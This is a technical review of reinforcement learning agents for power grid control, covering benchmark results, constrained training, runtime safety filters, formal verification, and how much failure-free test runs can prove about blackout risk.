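Most of these studies differ in several ways at once, so the table does not show how much each difference contributes. The three RL2Grid results are an exception, because only the rule changes. That rule, which tells an agent to do nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit, raised PPO's survival rate from 0.74 to 0.99 and the deep Q-network's from 0.07 to 0.86. It spares an agent thousands of unnecessary decisions, any of which could do damage. In Dogoulis and Cordy's test, an agent that picked its actions at random lasted only 1.6 steps on average, about eight minutes.

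Scores also depend on how hard the scenarios are. MARL2Grid-TR and Zetto and colleagues both use four-week episodes on a 14-substation network, but an agent that never acts survives 18% of an episode in the former and 10.5% in the latter, so Zetto and colleagues' scenarios are harder, at least for a passive agent. RL2Grid's main results do not include a do-nothing baseline, so it is unclear how much of its score of 0.74 comes from easy scenarios.

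The RL2Grid figures are averages over the last 500 episodes of training, not results from a separate set of test scenarios. MARL2Grid-TR's figures come from two years of test data, so they are better evidence of how an agent handles new weeks from the same data generator.

The best result in MARL2Grid-TR on this network was MAPPO's 0.79, compared with PPO's 0.38. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO in which each agent controls its own zone, while a shared critic evaluates their joint performance during training. The idle rule that helped so much in RL2Grid made results worse here, with survival settling at about 20%, hardly better than doing nothing. Marchesini and colleagues think that multiple agents need to practice coordinating their switching, and that the rule removes most of their chances to do so.

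### The 98.43% result

Among agents in this group tested on more than a few scenarios without RL2Grid's shortlist, Zetto and colleagues' tree search with the binary reward has the highest published survival rate. It ran the grid for an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps, and they write that it "effectively" solves the benchmark.

It is not entirely clear whether the agent had seen the test scenarios before. Zetto and colleagues write that they held back 10% of their 1,004 scenarios to test this agent and Rainbow PPO, but the caption of their results table refers to "101 training chronics". The caption probably means the held-back scenarios, since 101 is almost exactly 10% of 1,004. However, each figure is the peak that an agent reached during training, averaged over four runs. If Zetto and colleagues found the peak on the same scenarios, they used those scenarios to choose the best version of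 the agent, and its score on new ones would probably be a little lower.

The average also doesn't show how many scenarios ended in a blackout. The agent lost 127 steps per scenario on average, with a standard deviation of 515 steps between scenarios. These figures imply that at least 127²/(127² + 515²), or about 5.7%, of scenarios ended early. At least six of the 101 simulated months therefore ended in a blackout. No TSO could accept six regional blackouts in eight and a half years, even if the grid ran perfectly 98% of the time. The same calculation gives at least 19 blackouts for Rainbow PPO, which had a survival rate of 91.8%.

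Much of this agent's success comes from search. Zetto and colleagues also tried a version whose search had no guidance from a neural network. With the standard reward, it lasted 7,220 steps and needed less training than a search that used a learned policy to narrow its choices, which lasted 7,250 steps. They call a version that relied on learned values unattractive because it ran so slowly. They suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and rules than in the learned policy.

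The search depends on knowing future demand and generation. In its standard setting, it looks for actions that keep the grid safe for the next 200 steps, or almost 17 hours. According to Artelys, forecasts in the 2023 competition covered only the next hour. If the search takes demand and generation for the other 16 hours from the scenario, it has perfect foresight, and its results would be worse in a control room with real forecasts.

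On a network this small, even a much simpler search can be enough. Dogoulis and Cordy tested a program with no learning that simulates every available action one step ahead and takes the best. It completed all five of their test weeks. A learned agent that does the same on 14 substations may be faster, but its success does not show that learning was necessary.

### Results on larger networks

Scores in RL2Grid fall sharply on the larger networks, even though the agents in these tests had only 50 topology actions to choose from. The table shows PPO's survival rates; the rules were applied only to topology tasks.

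| Network | Topology, no rule | Topology, idle rule | Topology, return to original | Redispatch, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 36, with opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 118, maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 118, with opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The other algorithms scored no higher than 0.27 on any of the larger grids. Marchesini and colleagues left out the tests with the complete action lists because those tests were too demanding and the agents performed poorly. They also stopped every run after 48 hours of computing, so some agents might have improved with more training.

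In the paper's results, staying idle worked better than returning to the original topology only on the 14-substation grid. On each of the three larger grids, all three algorithms did better with the rule that restores the original topology. The paper's claim that staying idle works better therefore doesn't hold for the larger grids, and a rule tuned on the small grid would have been the wrong choice for them.

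MARL2Grid-TR reports much higher scores for redispatch on 118 substations. In tests on two years of data, PPO survived 67% of an episode and MAPPO 58%, compared with 29% for doing nothing. All the trained agents also used the idle rule and automatic line reconnection. Marchesini and colleagues trained them on data from February to expose them to difficult conditions. MAPPO was ahead after 3 million training steps, and PPO overtook it after about 10 million. MAPPO failed on the topology task for the same network.

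The survival rates of 0.67 in MARL2Grid-TR and 0.18 in RL2Grid differ largely because the episodes differ in length. A rate of 0.67 over MARL2Grid-TR's one week means that runs lasted 4.7 days on average, and 0.18 over RL2Grid's four weeks means 5 days. The tasks differ too much to rank the results, and a one-week episode cuts off runs that would have lasted longer.

In April 2026, Dogoulis and Cordy reported results for topology control on a grid with 118 substations and an opponent that can cut up to three lines at once. They trained a neural network to predict the worst loading after each action. Their agent uses these predictions to choose 512 candidates from 73,357 actions and to adjust a PPO policy's action probabilities. It survived 435 of 2,017 steps on average, compared with 113 for PPO alone. An adapted version of La Javaness's winning agent from 2023, restricted to topology actions,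 lasted 718 steps, which is still only two and a half days of a seven-day episode. Each average covers just five test weeks, so one unusually good or bad week could shift it by several hundred steps.

Wan and colleagues used large language models to help train an agent for the 2022 competition's 118-substation task. During training, the language model suggested better actions where the agent had done badly, and later adjusted the rewards for important decisions. The trained agent then ran the grid without it. The agent's survival rate was 54.3%, compared with 33.7% for an agent based on KAIST's 2020 design. The language models, Qwen2-7B and a 2024 version of GPT-4o, achieved about 20% on their own. Both are far behind current models, so their results are weak evidence of how a language model would do today.

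Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller, which has no learned decision rule, still has the strongest recent result on 118 substations, completing 706 of 764 one-week scenarios. It could use redispatch, curtailment and storage as well as topology changes, so its result is not directly comparable with those of agents that can only change topology. But anyone who proposes a learned agent for this task now has to explain why a transmission system operator should prefer it to such a program.

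### What learning adds

The clearest evidence in favour of learning is the redispatch test in MARL2Grid-TR, because it includes an agent that uses only the rules. This agent reconnects lines when it can and otherwise does nothing, and it survived 34% of an episode. PPO with the same rules survived 67% on the same data, so training about doubled survival time. Training does not always help, since MASAC, a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic, survived only 25%, less than the rules alone.

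Learning also raised scores in the 2020 competition, where Baidu's evolution strategy and Huawei's PPO training each added about 10 points to its team's earlier score. Huawei's final agent scored only 5 to 10 points higher than the search program it had learned from, because it had performed worse than that program after learning to imitate it. Marot and colleagues think that planning sequences of actions helped set these two agents apart. A program that simulates one action at a time cannot find a sequence whose first step makes the loading worse.

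The other argument for learning is speed, which matters more as the network grows. In Dogoulis and Cordy's tests on the 36-substation network, simulating all 66,978 actions took 184 milliseconds per step on average, including the many steps in which no action was needed. Their learned agent took less than one millisecond and earned 94.6% as much reward. In the 2020 competition, each agent had 30 minutes of computing time. If that covered all 24 test weeks, each step had about 37 milliseconds, too little for an exhaustive search. A real control room has more time for each decision, but its network also has far more possible actions.

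A typical winning agent combines a shortened action list, rules for when to act, a neural network that proposes actions, a simulator that checks them, and often an optimisation program for redispatch. The overall score measures all of these parts together, so even with these gains it is not a measure of learning. To find out what the neural network contributes, researchers have to run the agent with and without it on the same scenarios and report both results.

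How an agent divides decisions between a fixed rule and a neural network also matters for safety. Engineers can work out what a rule such as "do nothing below 95% loading" will do on their own grid, but they cannot do this for a neural network with millions of weights. In an agent with an idle rule, the neural network makes decisions only when a line is close to its limit or above it, which is when a bad action does the most harm. Such an agent may leave the grid alone for most of a month, and its survival rate includes all those quiet hours. A TSO would learn more about the neural network from a separate count of how often the agent had to act, and how often the grid came back within its limits afterwards.

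## Safety constraints and action filters inside the simulator

Most of the agents described so far learned to avoid blackouts only because a blackout ended their rewards. Designers can also make safety a separate requirement. They can limit the harm an agent may cause and train it to stay within that limit, or they can leave the training unchanged and add a filter that checks each action before the simulator carries it out.

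### Constraints and the Lagrangian method

Marchesini and colleagues write RL2Grid's safety requirements as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In a CMDP, the environment issues costs as well as rewards. A cost is a positive number that marks an unsafe event. The agent's task is to

maximise J_R(π) while keeping V_Cᵢ(π) ≤ τᵢ for every constraint i

Here J_R(π) is the expected total reward under the policy π, V_Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost i, and τᵢ is a threshold chosen by the designer. The designer can then limit overloads to 50 per episode, for example, without guessing how much reward to subtract for each one.

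Most learning algorithms can maximise only one number, so researchers usually fold the constraints back into the objective with a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ (V_Cᵢ(π) − τᵢ)

Each multiplier λᵢ weights the penalty for exceeding threshold i. Training changes the policy to raise L and adjusts the multipliers at the same time. A multiplier rises while its cost is above the threshold and falls towards zero once the cost is below it, so training can focus on reward again. PPO with this addition is known as Lagrangian PPO. Because the agent learns by breaking the limits, the method gives no protection during training. How well the agent respects the limits afterwards depends on how well the training succeeded.

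RL2Grid has two constraints, and each of its 32 topology tasks comes in a version with either one. The load-shedding and islanding constraint concerns blackouts. Its cost at step t is

C(t) = L(t) + I(t)

where L(t) is 1 if total generation falls short of total demand, and I(t) is 1 if part of the grid has split off from the rest. Both are otherwise 0. The threshold is zero. Either event ends the episode, so a whole episode costs 0, 1 or 2, and the constraint amounts to a ban on blackouts.

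The overload constraint has the cost

C(t) = Σ_ℓ (O_ℓ(t) + D_ℓ(t))

where the sum runs over all lines. O_ℓ(t) is 1 if line ℓ is above its thermal limit, and D_ℓ(t) is 1 if the simulator has disconnected the line because of a lasting overload. The total over an episode has to stay below a fixed threshold.

MARL2Grid-TR uses the same two costs, but all the agents share them. Marchesini and colleagues chose shared costs after discussions with grid operators, because switching in one zone can overload a line in another.

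### What a limit on average cost permits

An operator's limits apply at every moment. For line loadings, the requirement is

ρ_ℓ(t) ≤ 1 for every line ℓ and every step t

Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that limits of this kind describe power systems better, but they use totals over an episode because existing algorithms handle them more easily.

With a threshold of zero, the two kinds of limit agree in principle. Costs are never negative, so their expected total can be zero only if violations have zero probability in the scenarios that the generator produces. With any higher threshold, episodes with few violations can offset episodes with many. For example, the default rules of Grid2Op allow a line to repeatedly run above its limit for two steps and just below it for one. Over a four-week episode of 8,064 steps, this pattern adds up to a cost of 5,376. If it happens in one episode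 out of 120 and the other 119 have no overloads, the average cost is about 45, and the agent satisfies a threshold of 50. The cost also doesn't depend on the size of an overload, so a line at 1.01 times its limit adds as much as one at 1.9 times.

An early blackout can help an agent meet the overload constraint, because costs stop accumulating when the episode fails. In the earlier example with three substations and 55 MW lines, an agent that does nothing blacks out the town 20 minutes after the first overload, with a total overload cost of about 11. An agent that keeps the same grid running for a month, with a single line overloaded in 60 of the 8,064 steps, has a cost of at least 60. Under a threshold of 50, only the agent that caused the blackout meets the constraint. Survival still earns more reward, but if λ becomes large enough, the agent does better by ending the episode early.

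Another weakness is that the formula for expected cost discounts future costs in the same way as future rewards. RL2Grid's discount factor is so low that, if the formula is taken literally, a policy that always blacks out the grid on the second day would have an expected cost of almost zero at the start of the month.

### How the constrained agents did

In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues tested Lagrangian PPO only on the easiest topology task, which has 14 substations and 50 actions. Ordinary PPO had a survival rate of 0.74 on this task. The constrained agents did much worse, often exceeded their thresholds, and violated line limits more severely than ordinary PPO. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the constrained agents struggled so much to learn the task that they controlled nothing well, including overloads.

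The results in MARL2Grid-TR are similar. The table gives survival rates on the 14-substation grid over two years of test data.

| Algorithm | No constraint | Blackout constraint | Overload constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (several agents) | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| PPO (one agent) | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

An agent that never acts scores 0.18 on the same data, so the best constrained agents barely improved on inaction. The other three results are far below 0.18. A survival rate of 0.01 means that the grid lasted less than seven hours on average, so these agents' own actions caused it to fail.

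Marchesini and colleagues found that the constrained agents tended to settle on a single topology change that gave the lines some extra margin and kept the grid running for about a fifth of the episode. The paper nevertheless calls their constraint satisfaction "promising". For the blackout constraint, this can only refer to a low average cost. With a survival rate of 0.19, at least 81% of the test episodes must have ended early, and each of those exceeded the limit of zero. For the overload constraint, an agent whose episodes last a few hours has little time to accumulate costs, so a low total is weak evidence of how well it would prevent overloads over a month.

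The Lagrangian method itself may explain part of the failure. With a threshold of zero, the basic version can never lower the multiplier λ, because the constraint cost cannot fall below zero. An exploring agent keeps causing blackouts, so λ keeps rising until the reward has little effect on training. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Two details of RL2Grid make its comparison harder to interpret. The reward includes a fixed penalty for disconnected lines only in the tasks without constraints, so the constrained agents trained on a different reward. The paper's constraint thresholds are also inconsistent. The main text sets the blackout threshold to zero, but the appendix gives zero for overloads and 50 for blackouts. MARL2Grid-TR has zero for blackouts and 50 for overloads, so the labels in RL2Grid's appendix are probably swapped. If the training runs used the appendix values, the blackout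 constraint had no effect, because the quantity it limits can't exceed 2 in any episode.

These experiments show that adding a constraint to the training objective doesn't make an agent safe. Here, it made the agent worse even by the measure it was supposed to improve. The experiments tested only one family of methods on one small grid, so they don't show that constraints are useless for grid control.

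### Filtering actions at run time

A filter, or safety shield, stands between the agent and the grid. In its simplest form, it works in three stages:

1. The agent proposes an action, ã.
2. The filter simulates ã one step ahead and reads off the highest predicted line loading.
3. If that loading is at or below a threshold ρ_max, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes another action, usually "do nothing".

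An action filter doesn't require retraining the policy, and it works the same way however the agent chose its action. It applies the safety limit at every step rather than on average. Grid2Op's `simulate` function makes such a filter easy to build.

A filter that falls back on doing nothing can cause a blackout that the agent would have prevented. In the three-substation example, two 5 MW steps of redispatch clear the overload just in time, but the first only lowers the loading from 1.09 to 1.03. A filter with a threshold of 1 would reject that first step and do nothing instead. The loading stays at 1.09, the filter rejects the same proposal again five minutes later, and the line trips, causing a blackout. When a grid is already overloaded, a better rule is to accept any action that leaves it in a better state than doing nothing would.

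### A filter tested on two grids

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained agents with PPO on the 14-substation grid, added a filter, and then ran them on a larger grid without retraining. The paper claims that the filter makes safety an "invariant" that holds regardless of how good the policy is, and that the design transfers to grids the agent has never seen.

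According to the paper's appendix, an agent in the experiments can only do nothing or disconnect a single line. On the 14-substation grid, which has 20 lines, that makes 21 actions. The main text also mentions redispatch, reconnecting lines and changes within substations, but none of these is on the appendix's list. If an action's predicted loading is above 0.98, the filter rejects it and does nothing instead.

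The table shows the two main tests. Each episode lasts at most 200 steps, or 16 hours and 40 minutes if a step is the usual five minutes. Peak loading is the highest loading on any line during an episode, averaged over the episodes.

| Test | Agent | Steps survived | Peak loading | Rejections per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, one line forced out | PPO, no filter | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
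| | PPO with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical, with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | PPO, no filter | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Filter only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical, no filter | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchical, with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Across the 20 episodes of the outage test, the filter more than tripled PPO's average survival time. But the filtered agent's peak loading still averaged 1.14, even though the filter is meant to keep every loading below 0.98. A filter can only choose among the available actions, so it can't prevent an overload when every action, including doing nothing, leads to one.

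The filtered agent may have put itself in that position. The hierarchical agent started from the same kind of outage and had an average peak of only 0.85, so the outages alone did not make overloads unavoidable. The likely cause is a series of disconnections that each passed the check at the time but together left too few lines for the next rise in demand. This explanation fits the results of a test without outages, in which agents that picked actions at random with the filter on lasted an average of only 102 of 200 steps. If the filter kept the grid safe regardless of the policy, these agents would have lasted all 200.

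The hierarchical agent's result looks excellent, but its cause is unclear. The filter rejected one action in every four episodes, so it can't have contributed much. Malik describes the agent's upper layer as a policy that chooses from the short list of actions and its lower layer as the filter, but this description also fits the ordinary agent with a filter. An agent that hardly ever acts would produce the same pattern of full survival, moderate loading and almost no rejections. Malik didn't test an agent that never acts. In MARL2Grid-TR, such an agent keeps a 14-substation grid running for about 1,450 steps on average, seven times the length of Malik's episodes. Those scenarios differ from Malik's and have no forced outage at the start, but Malik's study clearly needed a do-nothing baseline.

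On the larger grid, all four agents lasted the full 200 steps, including the two without a filter, so this test cannot show that the filter or the hierarchy made the transfer safe. PPO without a filter also had nearly the same peak loading as the complete system, 0.88 compared with 0.87. The filter rejected the hierarchical agent's proposals 12.4 times per episode on the larger grid, about 50 times as often as in the outage test on the grid where it had trained, which suggests that the policy transferred badly.

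Malik also overstates the size of the larger grid, giving it as 118 buses when its 59 lines and 37 loads match the 36-substation grid in RL2Grid. The paper does not explain how a neural network built for 20 lines can take readings from 59 and choose among 60 actions.

Malik lists several limitations. The filter needs a fast, reliable model of the grid, and on a real grid it would have to use approximations. It checks only one step ahead, so it can miss overloads that develop later. The fixed list of actions may exclude the best response in an unusual situation. Malik calls for tests in more detailed simulators and with human operators.

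### What a filter can guarantee

If the filter uses the environment itself as its model and nothing unexpected happens during the next step, any action it accepts will keep every loading within the threshold for that step. This guarantee covers only one step, and it applies only if the filter finds an acceptable action.

To protect a whole episode, the filter has to keep the grid inside a set of states K with a stronger property. For every state s in K, there must be an action a such that

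f(s, a, w) is in K for every disturbance w that the filter has to withstand

where f gives the next state. Every state in K must also satisfy the line limits. As long as the grid starts in K and the filter allows only actions that keep it there, a safe action always exists. A one-step filter checks only that the next state is within limits, and the next state can satisfy every limit and still have no safe way forward.

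The three-substation grid shows the difference. Suppose the town uses 50 MW at night and 80 MW in the evening. At night, the agent opens one of the two lines on the route through B. All 50 MW then flow over the direct line, loading it to 0.91, and the filter approves the action. The next day, the direct line overloads when demand passes 55 MW. If the agent can't reconnect lines, as in Malik's experiments, no action helps, and the town loses power. With all three lines in service, the highest loading that evening would have been 0.97, so the outage was caused by the switch that the filter approved the night before.

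A filter that simulated the whole day or ran an N-1 check would have rejected that switch. With all three lines in service at night, the grid can lose any one of them and stay within its limits. After the switch, losing the direct line cuts off the town. On the test networks, an N-1 check is computationally practical if the filter has only a few actions to examine.

The simulate function's predictions are not exact even in Grid2Op, and on a real grid the filter's model also contains errors. If the error in every predicted loading were known to be at most ε, a threshold of 1 − ε would restore the one-step guarantee. Malik's threshold of 0.98 therefore covers errors of up to 0.02. If hot, still weather lowers a line's true limit to 5% below the model's value, a predicted loading of 0.98 is really 1.03. A threshold of 0.90 would cover this, but it would also reject many harmless actions and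 more often leave no action that passes the filter. Some errors are too large for any reasonable margin. For example, if the model shows a switch as closed when it is open, the predicted flows may be entirely wrong.

A filter with a wrong model still catches the mistakes that its model can predict, as the security checks that control rooms already run do, but it no longer guarantees safety. Making the filter faster can add another source of error. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* treats the computation needed to check actions online as one of the two central problems in topology control, and uses a neural network to predict the risk of overload after each action. A filter built on such predictions would be faster, but its approval would depend on a second neural network being right.

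### Formal verification

A test shows how a neural network behaves for the inputs someone tried. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a range. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, divide the methods into those that examine a single decision and those that examine a whole sequence of decisions. (Marchesini is also the lead author of RL2Grid.)

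To verify a single decision, an engineer specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The verifier determines whether any input in X produces an output in Y. For a grid agent, X could contain all readings within 2% of the current ones, and Y could be the decision to open a particular line. A proof that Y is unreachable from X would mean that no measurement error of up to 2% can make the agent open the line.

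The exact problem is NP-hard, so fast verifiers use bounds to calculate a simple region guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from X. If the region does not overlap with Y, the proof is complete. If it does, the bounds may only be too loose, so the verifier splits X into smaller pieces and tries again. Other methods map the inputs that lead to forbidden outputs. On one aircraft collision-avoidance task in the survey, an exact method of this kind took an hour and 46 minutes, while a probabilistic method found about 90% of the dangerous region in 0.3 seconds, with a small error.

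A proof about a single decision does not cover that decision's effect on the grid. Verifying a sequence of decisions requires a model of the environment and a proof that no possible course of events leads to an unsafe state. The bounds usually loosen with every step. Marzari and colleagues report that this kind of verification has no standard benchmarks yet, and that researchers have demonstrated runtime shields with guarantees mainly on small problems with a limited set of choices. Most methods also assume that the model of the environment is accurate, so they have the same weakness as a filter.

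The largest grids in this area come from work on single decisions. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) verified neural networks that imitate an optimal-power-flow program. Given the demand at each node, such a network predicts the cheapest acceptable state of the grid thousands of times faster than the program does. Giraud and colleagues calculated a ceiling on how far the predicted voltages could go beyond their limits for any demand between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. They also trained a second version of each network with a penalty on this worst case. The table compares the ceilings with the worst violations in 5,000 test samples, as multiples of the nominal voltage.

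| Grid | Ordinary training: worst in tests | Ordinary training: proven ceiling | Worst-case penalty: worst in tests | Worst-case penalty: proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the ceiling. A ceiling of 53 times the nominal voltage mostly reflects loose bounds, but it also shows that 5,000 nearly perfect samples were almost no evidence about the rest of the range. The penalty lowered the ceilings greatly, but a ceiling of 0.35 is still much too high for a grid that has to keep its voltage within about 5% of nominal.

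"Verified" here means that the researchers calculated an upper bound on violations of a limit. The limit is proven to hold only if that bound is zero. On the 57-bus grid, the neural network trained with the penalty reached zero for line currents. This result applies to the state that the network predicts, which does not exactly match the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the network trained with the penalty matched only about 85% of the active power at individual loads on average.

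Line switching is closer to the work of a topology agent. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to decide which lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfire, on grids with 14, 24 and 118 buses. The exact optimisation takes more than 15 hours on the largest grid. They then searched for the demand and fire risks for which a neural network's decisions would cut off the most customers, even after an operator had adjusted the generators as well as possible. The search always found worse cases than random sampling did. It gives a lower bound on the worst case, so it can prove that a neural network is dangerous but not that it is safe.

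For sequences of events, the proven results are on smaller grids. According to Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, earlier researchers had verified models with 14 and 30 buses, but without a safety filter in the control loop. Albustami and colleagues add one and verify the combined system on a small textbook grid with two areas and on the IEEE 39-bus grid. Their filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the frequency ω of a generator, for example,

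h = Δω_max² − (ω − ω₀)²

where ω₀ is the nominal frequency and Δω_max the largest deviation allowed. In the simplest case, the filter makes the smallest change to a controller's command that ensures

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the grid comes to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not move outwards at all. This is the continuous counterpart of keeping a grid inside the set K. A separate calculation then encloses every course of events that can follow from disturbances of a given size, and proves that none of them leaves the safe region.

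The proof requires an accurate model, disturbances that stay within the stated bounds, and smooth equations. Albustami and colleagues exclude the moments when equipment switches or reaches a hard limit. Their controllers adjust settings such as a generator's reference values, while a topology agent acts by switching.

Formal verification is harder on larger grids. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) presents a method for judging whether a grid will remain stable, but uses sampling instead of formal verification for medium-sized systems because verification takes too much computation. Topology agents are also hard to verify because they change the grid's equations every time they act. A proof about an agent's behaviour over a day would have to cover every topology it could reach, and even the 14-substation grid has about 1.4 billion.

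## How much a run without failures can prove

Formal proofs do not yet cover an agent's behaviour over a whole day on a large grid, so the case for an agent usually rests on its completed test episodes. An agent with a perfect test record can still fail, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of all the episodes that a scenario generator can produce, and the n test episodes are independent draws from that generator. The chance that the agent completes every one of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out any value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

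p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An agent whose true failure rate equals this bound still has a one-in-twenty chance of recording no failures.

In Malik's outage test of an action filter, the best agent completed all 20 episodes of 200 steps. With n = 20, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%, so the agent could still fail in about one of every seven such episodes. At five minutes per step, the test covers just under 14 days of grid time. Malik doesn't state the number of episodes for the comparison on the larger grid, so the paper's default of five presumably applies. If an agent completed all five, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 45%.

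Transmission system operators judge reliability over years rather than episodes. If blackouts happen at a constant average rate, a run of T years without a blackout rules out any rate above about 3/T per year. To support the claim "less than one blackout in ten years", an agent therefore needs about 30 failure-free years, or some 390 episodes of 28 days, on scenarios that match reality. If the agent has one blackout during the test, it needs 47 years in total, and with two it needs 63.

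At 10 milliseconds per step, a single processor would simulate 30 years in about nine hours, although an agent that simulates many candidate actions would take much longer. It is harder to produce 30 years of scenarios that are realistic and different from one another.

### Published tests and the reliability of real grids

The table applies the bound to tests from earlier sections. The third column gives the strongest claim each test could have supported if the agent had never failed.

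| Test | Grid time | Claim after a clean record: less than one blackout in | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik, 20 episodes that start with an outage | 14 days | 4.6 days | None |
| L2RPN 2020, robustness track, 24 weeks | 5.5 months | 8 weeks | At least 9, for every agent |
| Marchesini and colleagues, MARL2Grid-TR | 2 years | 8 months | At least 21% of four-week episodes (best agent, 14 substations) |
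| Zetto and colleagues, 101 episodes | 7.7 years | 2.6 years | At least 6 |
| Krame Kadurha and colleagues, 764 weeks | 14.6 years | 4.9 years | 58 |

None of these tests was long enough to support a claim of ten years, even if the agent had never failed. In most of them, the agents failed so often that the bound for zero failures is irrelevant. Even Zetto and colleagues' best agent averaged at least one blackout about every 15 months.

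Real grids fail much less often. ENTSO-E's *ICS 2024 Annual Report* (2025), from the association of European transmission system operators, counts 11,892 notable events in 2024. Only 30 of them reached the two highest severity levels, all from one incident on 21 June that blacked out Albania, Montenegro, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Just under 40 operators supplied data, so three blackouts amount to one per operator every 13 years, but one incident in one year is a very weak basis for a rate. Another blackout hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, calls it the largest in Europe since Italy's in 2003.

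If Great Britain's grid suddenly loses a lot of generation, its frequency drops below the normal 50 hertz, and at 48.8 hertz automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers. NESO, the country's system operator, expects frequency to fall that far about once in 30 years under the policy recommended in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025). Grid2Op doesn't model frequency, but the estimate gives an idea of the standard for a real grid. An agent would need about 90 failure-free years, or 1,170 four-week episodes, to support a claim of less than one blackout in 30 years. Since the grid already carries other risks, an operator would want the agent to add only a small fraction to them. Showing that it adds less than a tenth of the once-in-30-years rate would take 900 failure-free years.

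### Why the bound is too generous

The formula assumes that episodes are independent, but test episodes often share weather. In MARL2Grid-TR, Marchesini and colleagues start episodes at random points in data that span at most several years. Two four-week episodes that begin a week apart share three weeks of demand and wind. If researchers drew 100 such episodes from two years of data, the test would cover 7.7 years of grid time but at most two years of distinct conditions.

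A rule from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If n episodes come in groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have correlation r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent episodes. Suppose 100 episodes use ten weather patterns, ten episodes each. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only 18 independent ones, and the bound for a clean record rises from 3% to about 15%. If all the episodes with the same weather succeed or fail together, they are worth ten, and the bound is 26%.

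All the episodes also share one generator, and no correction for sample size can repair the flaws in its weather.

Selecting which results to report weakens the evidence further. Suppose a team trains ten agents, each of which fails in 5% of episodes, and tests each on its own 20 episodes. Each agent has a 36% chance of finishing without a failure, so the chance that at least one of the ten does so is almost 99%. If the team publishes only that agent's result, the 13.9% bound on its failure rate no longer holds at the stated confidence. A standard correction for ten attempts raises the bound to 23%. The same problem arises when researchers save many versions of one agent during training and report the best, or when they repair an agent after a failure and retest it on the same scenarios. The simplest remedy is a single final run on hidden scenarios, as in the 2022 competition.

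Short episodes are also easier than the same number of hours in a row, because each new episode returns the grid to its starting state. On a real grid, the agent starts each day with the previous day's switching still in place. Malik's episodes last less than 17 hours, so an action that removes a spare path in the morning may never be tested by the next day's peak. The 4.6 days in the table assume that the risk per hour stays the same in continuous operation, which 17-hour episodes cannot confirm.

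Finally, the bound depends on the number of failed episodes, which can't be worked out from the average survival time alone. In another of Malik's tests, on a grid the agent had not trained on, 20 episodes lasted an average of 190.2 out of 200 steps. That average could result from one early failure or 20 late ones.

### Making rare failures appear more often

Waiting for rare failures in ordinary scenarios wastes most of the computing time on quiet weeks. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then giving each failure less weight to compensate. The estimated failure probability is

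p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ F(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if the agent fails in scenario xᵢ and 0 otherwise, f is the scenario's probability in reality, and g is its probability in the test.

Suppose a power line fails during the evening peak in one week out of 1,000, and the agent loses the grid in 40% of those weeks, so the true risk from this outage is 0.04% per week. A tester who forces the outage in half of 200 simulated weeks will see about 40 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 40 × 0.002/200 = 0.04%, with a standard error of about a seventh of that. Ordinary sampling would need 125,000 weeks, or 2,400 years, for the same precision.

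This precision applies only to the outage that the tester thought of. The other 100 weeks test the agent against everything else, and if they contain no failures, the bound on the remaining risk is still 3% per week, 75 times the measured risk from that outage. The weights also depend on f. If the line actually fails at the peak in one week out of 100, the estimate is ten times too low, however many weeks the tester simulates.

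Splitting methods suit failures that develop in stages. The tester defines levels of increasing danger, such as a first overload, a first trip and a second trip, and copies every run that reaches the next level. Each copy continues with different random events. If a blackout requires four stages and one run in ten gets through each, its probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, the tester needs 4,000 partial runs to estimate this to within about 20%. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 280,000 complete runs.

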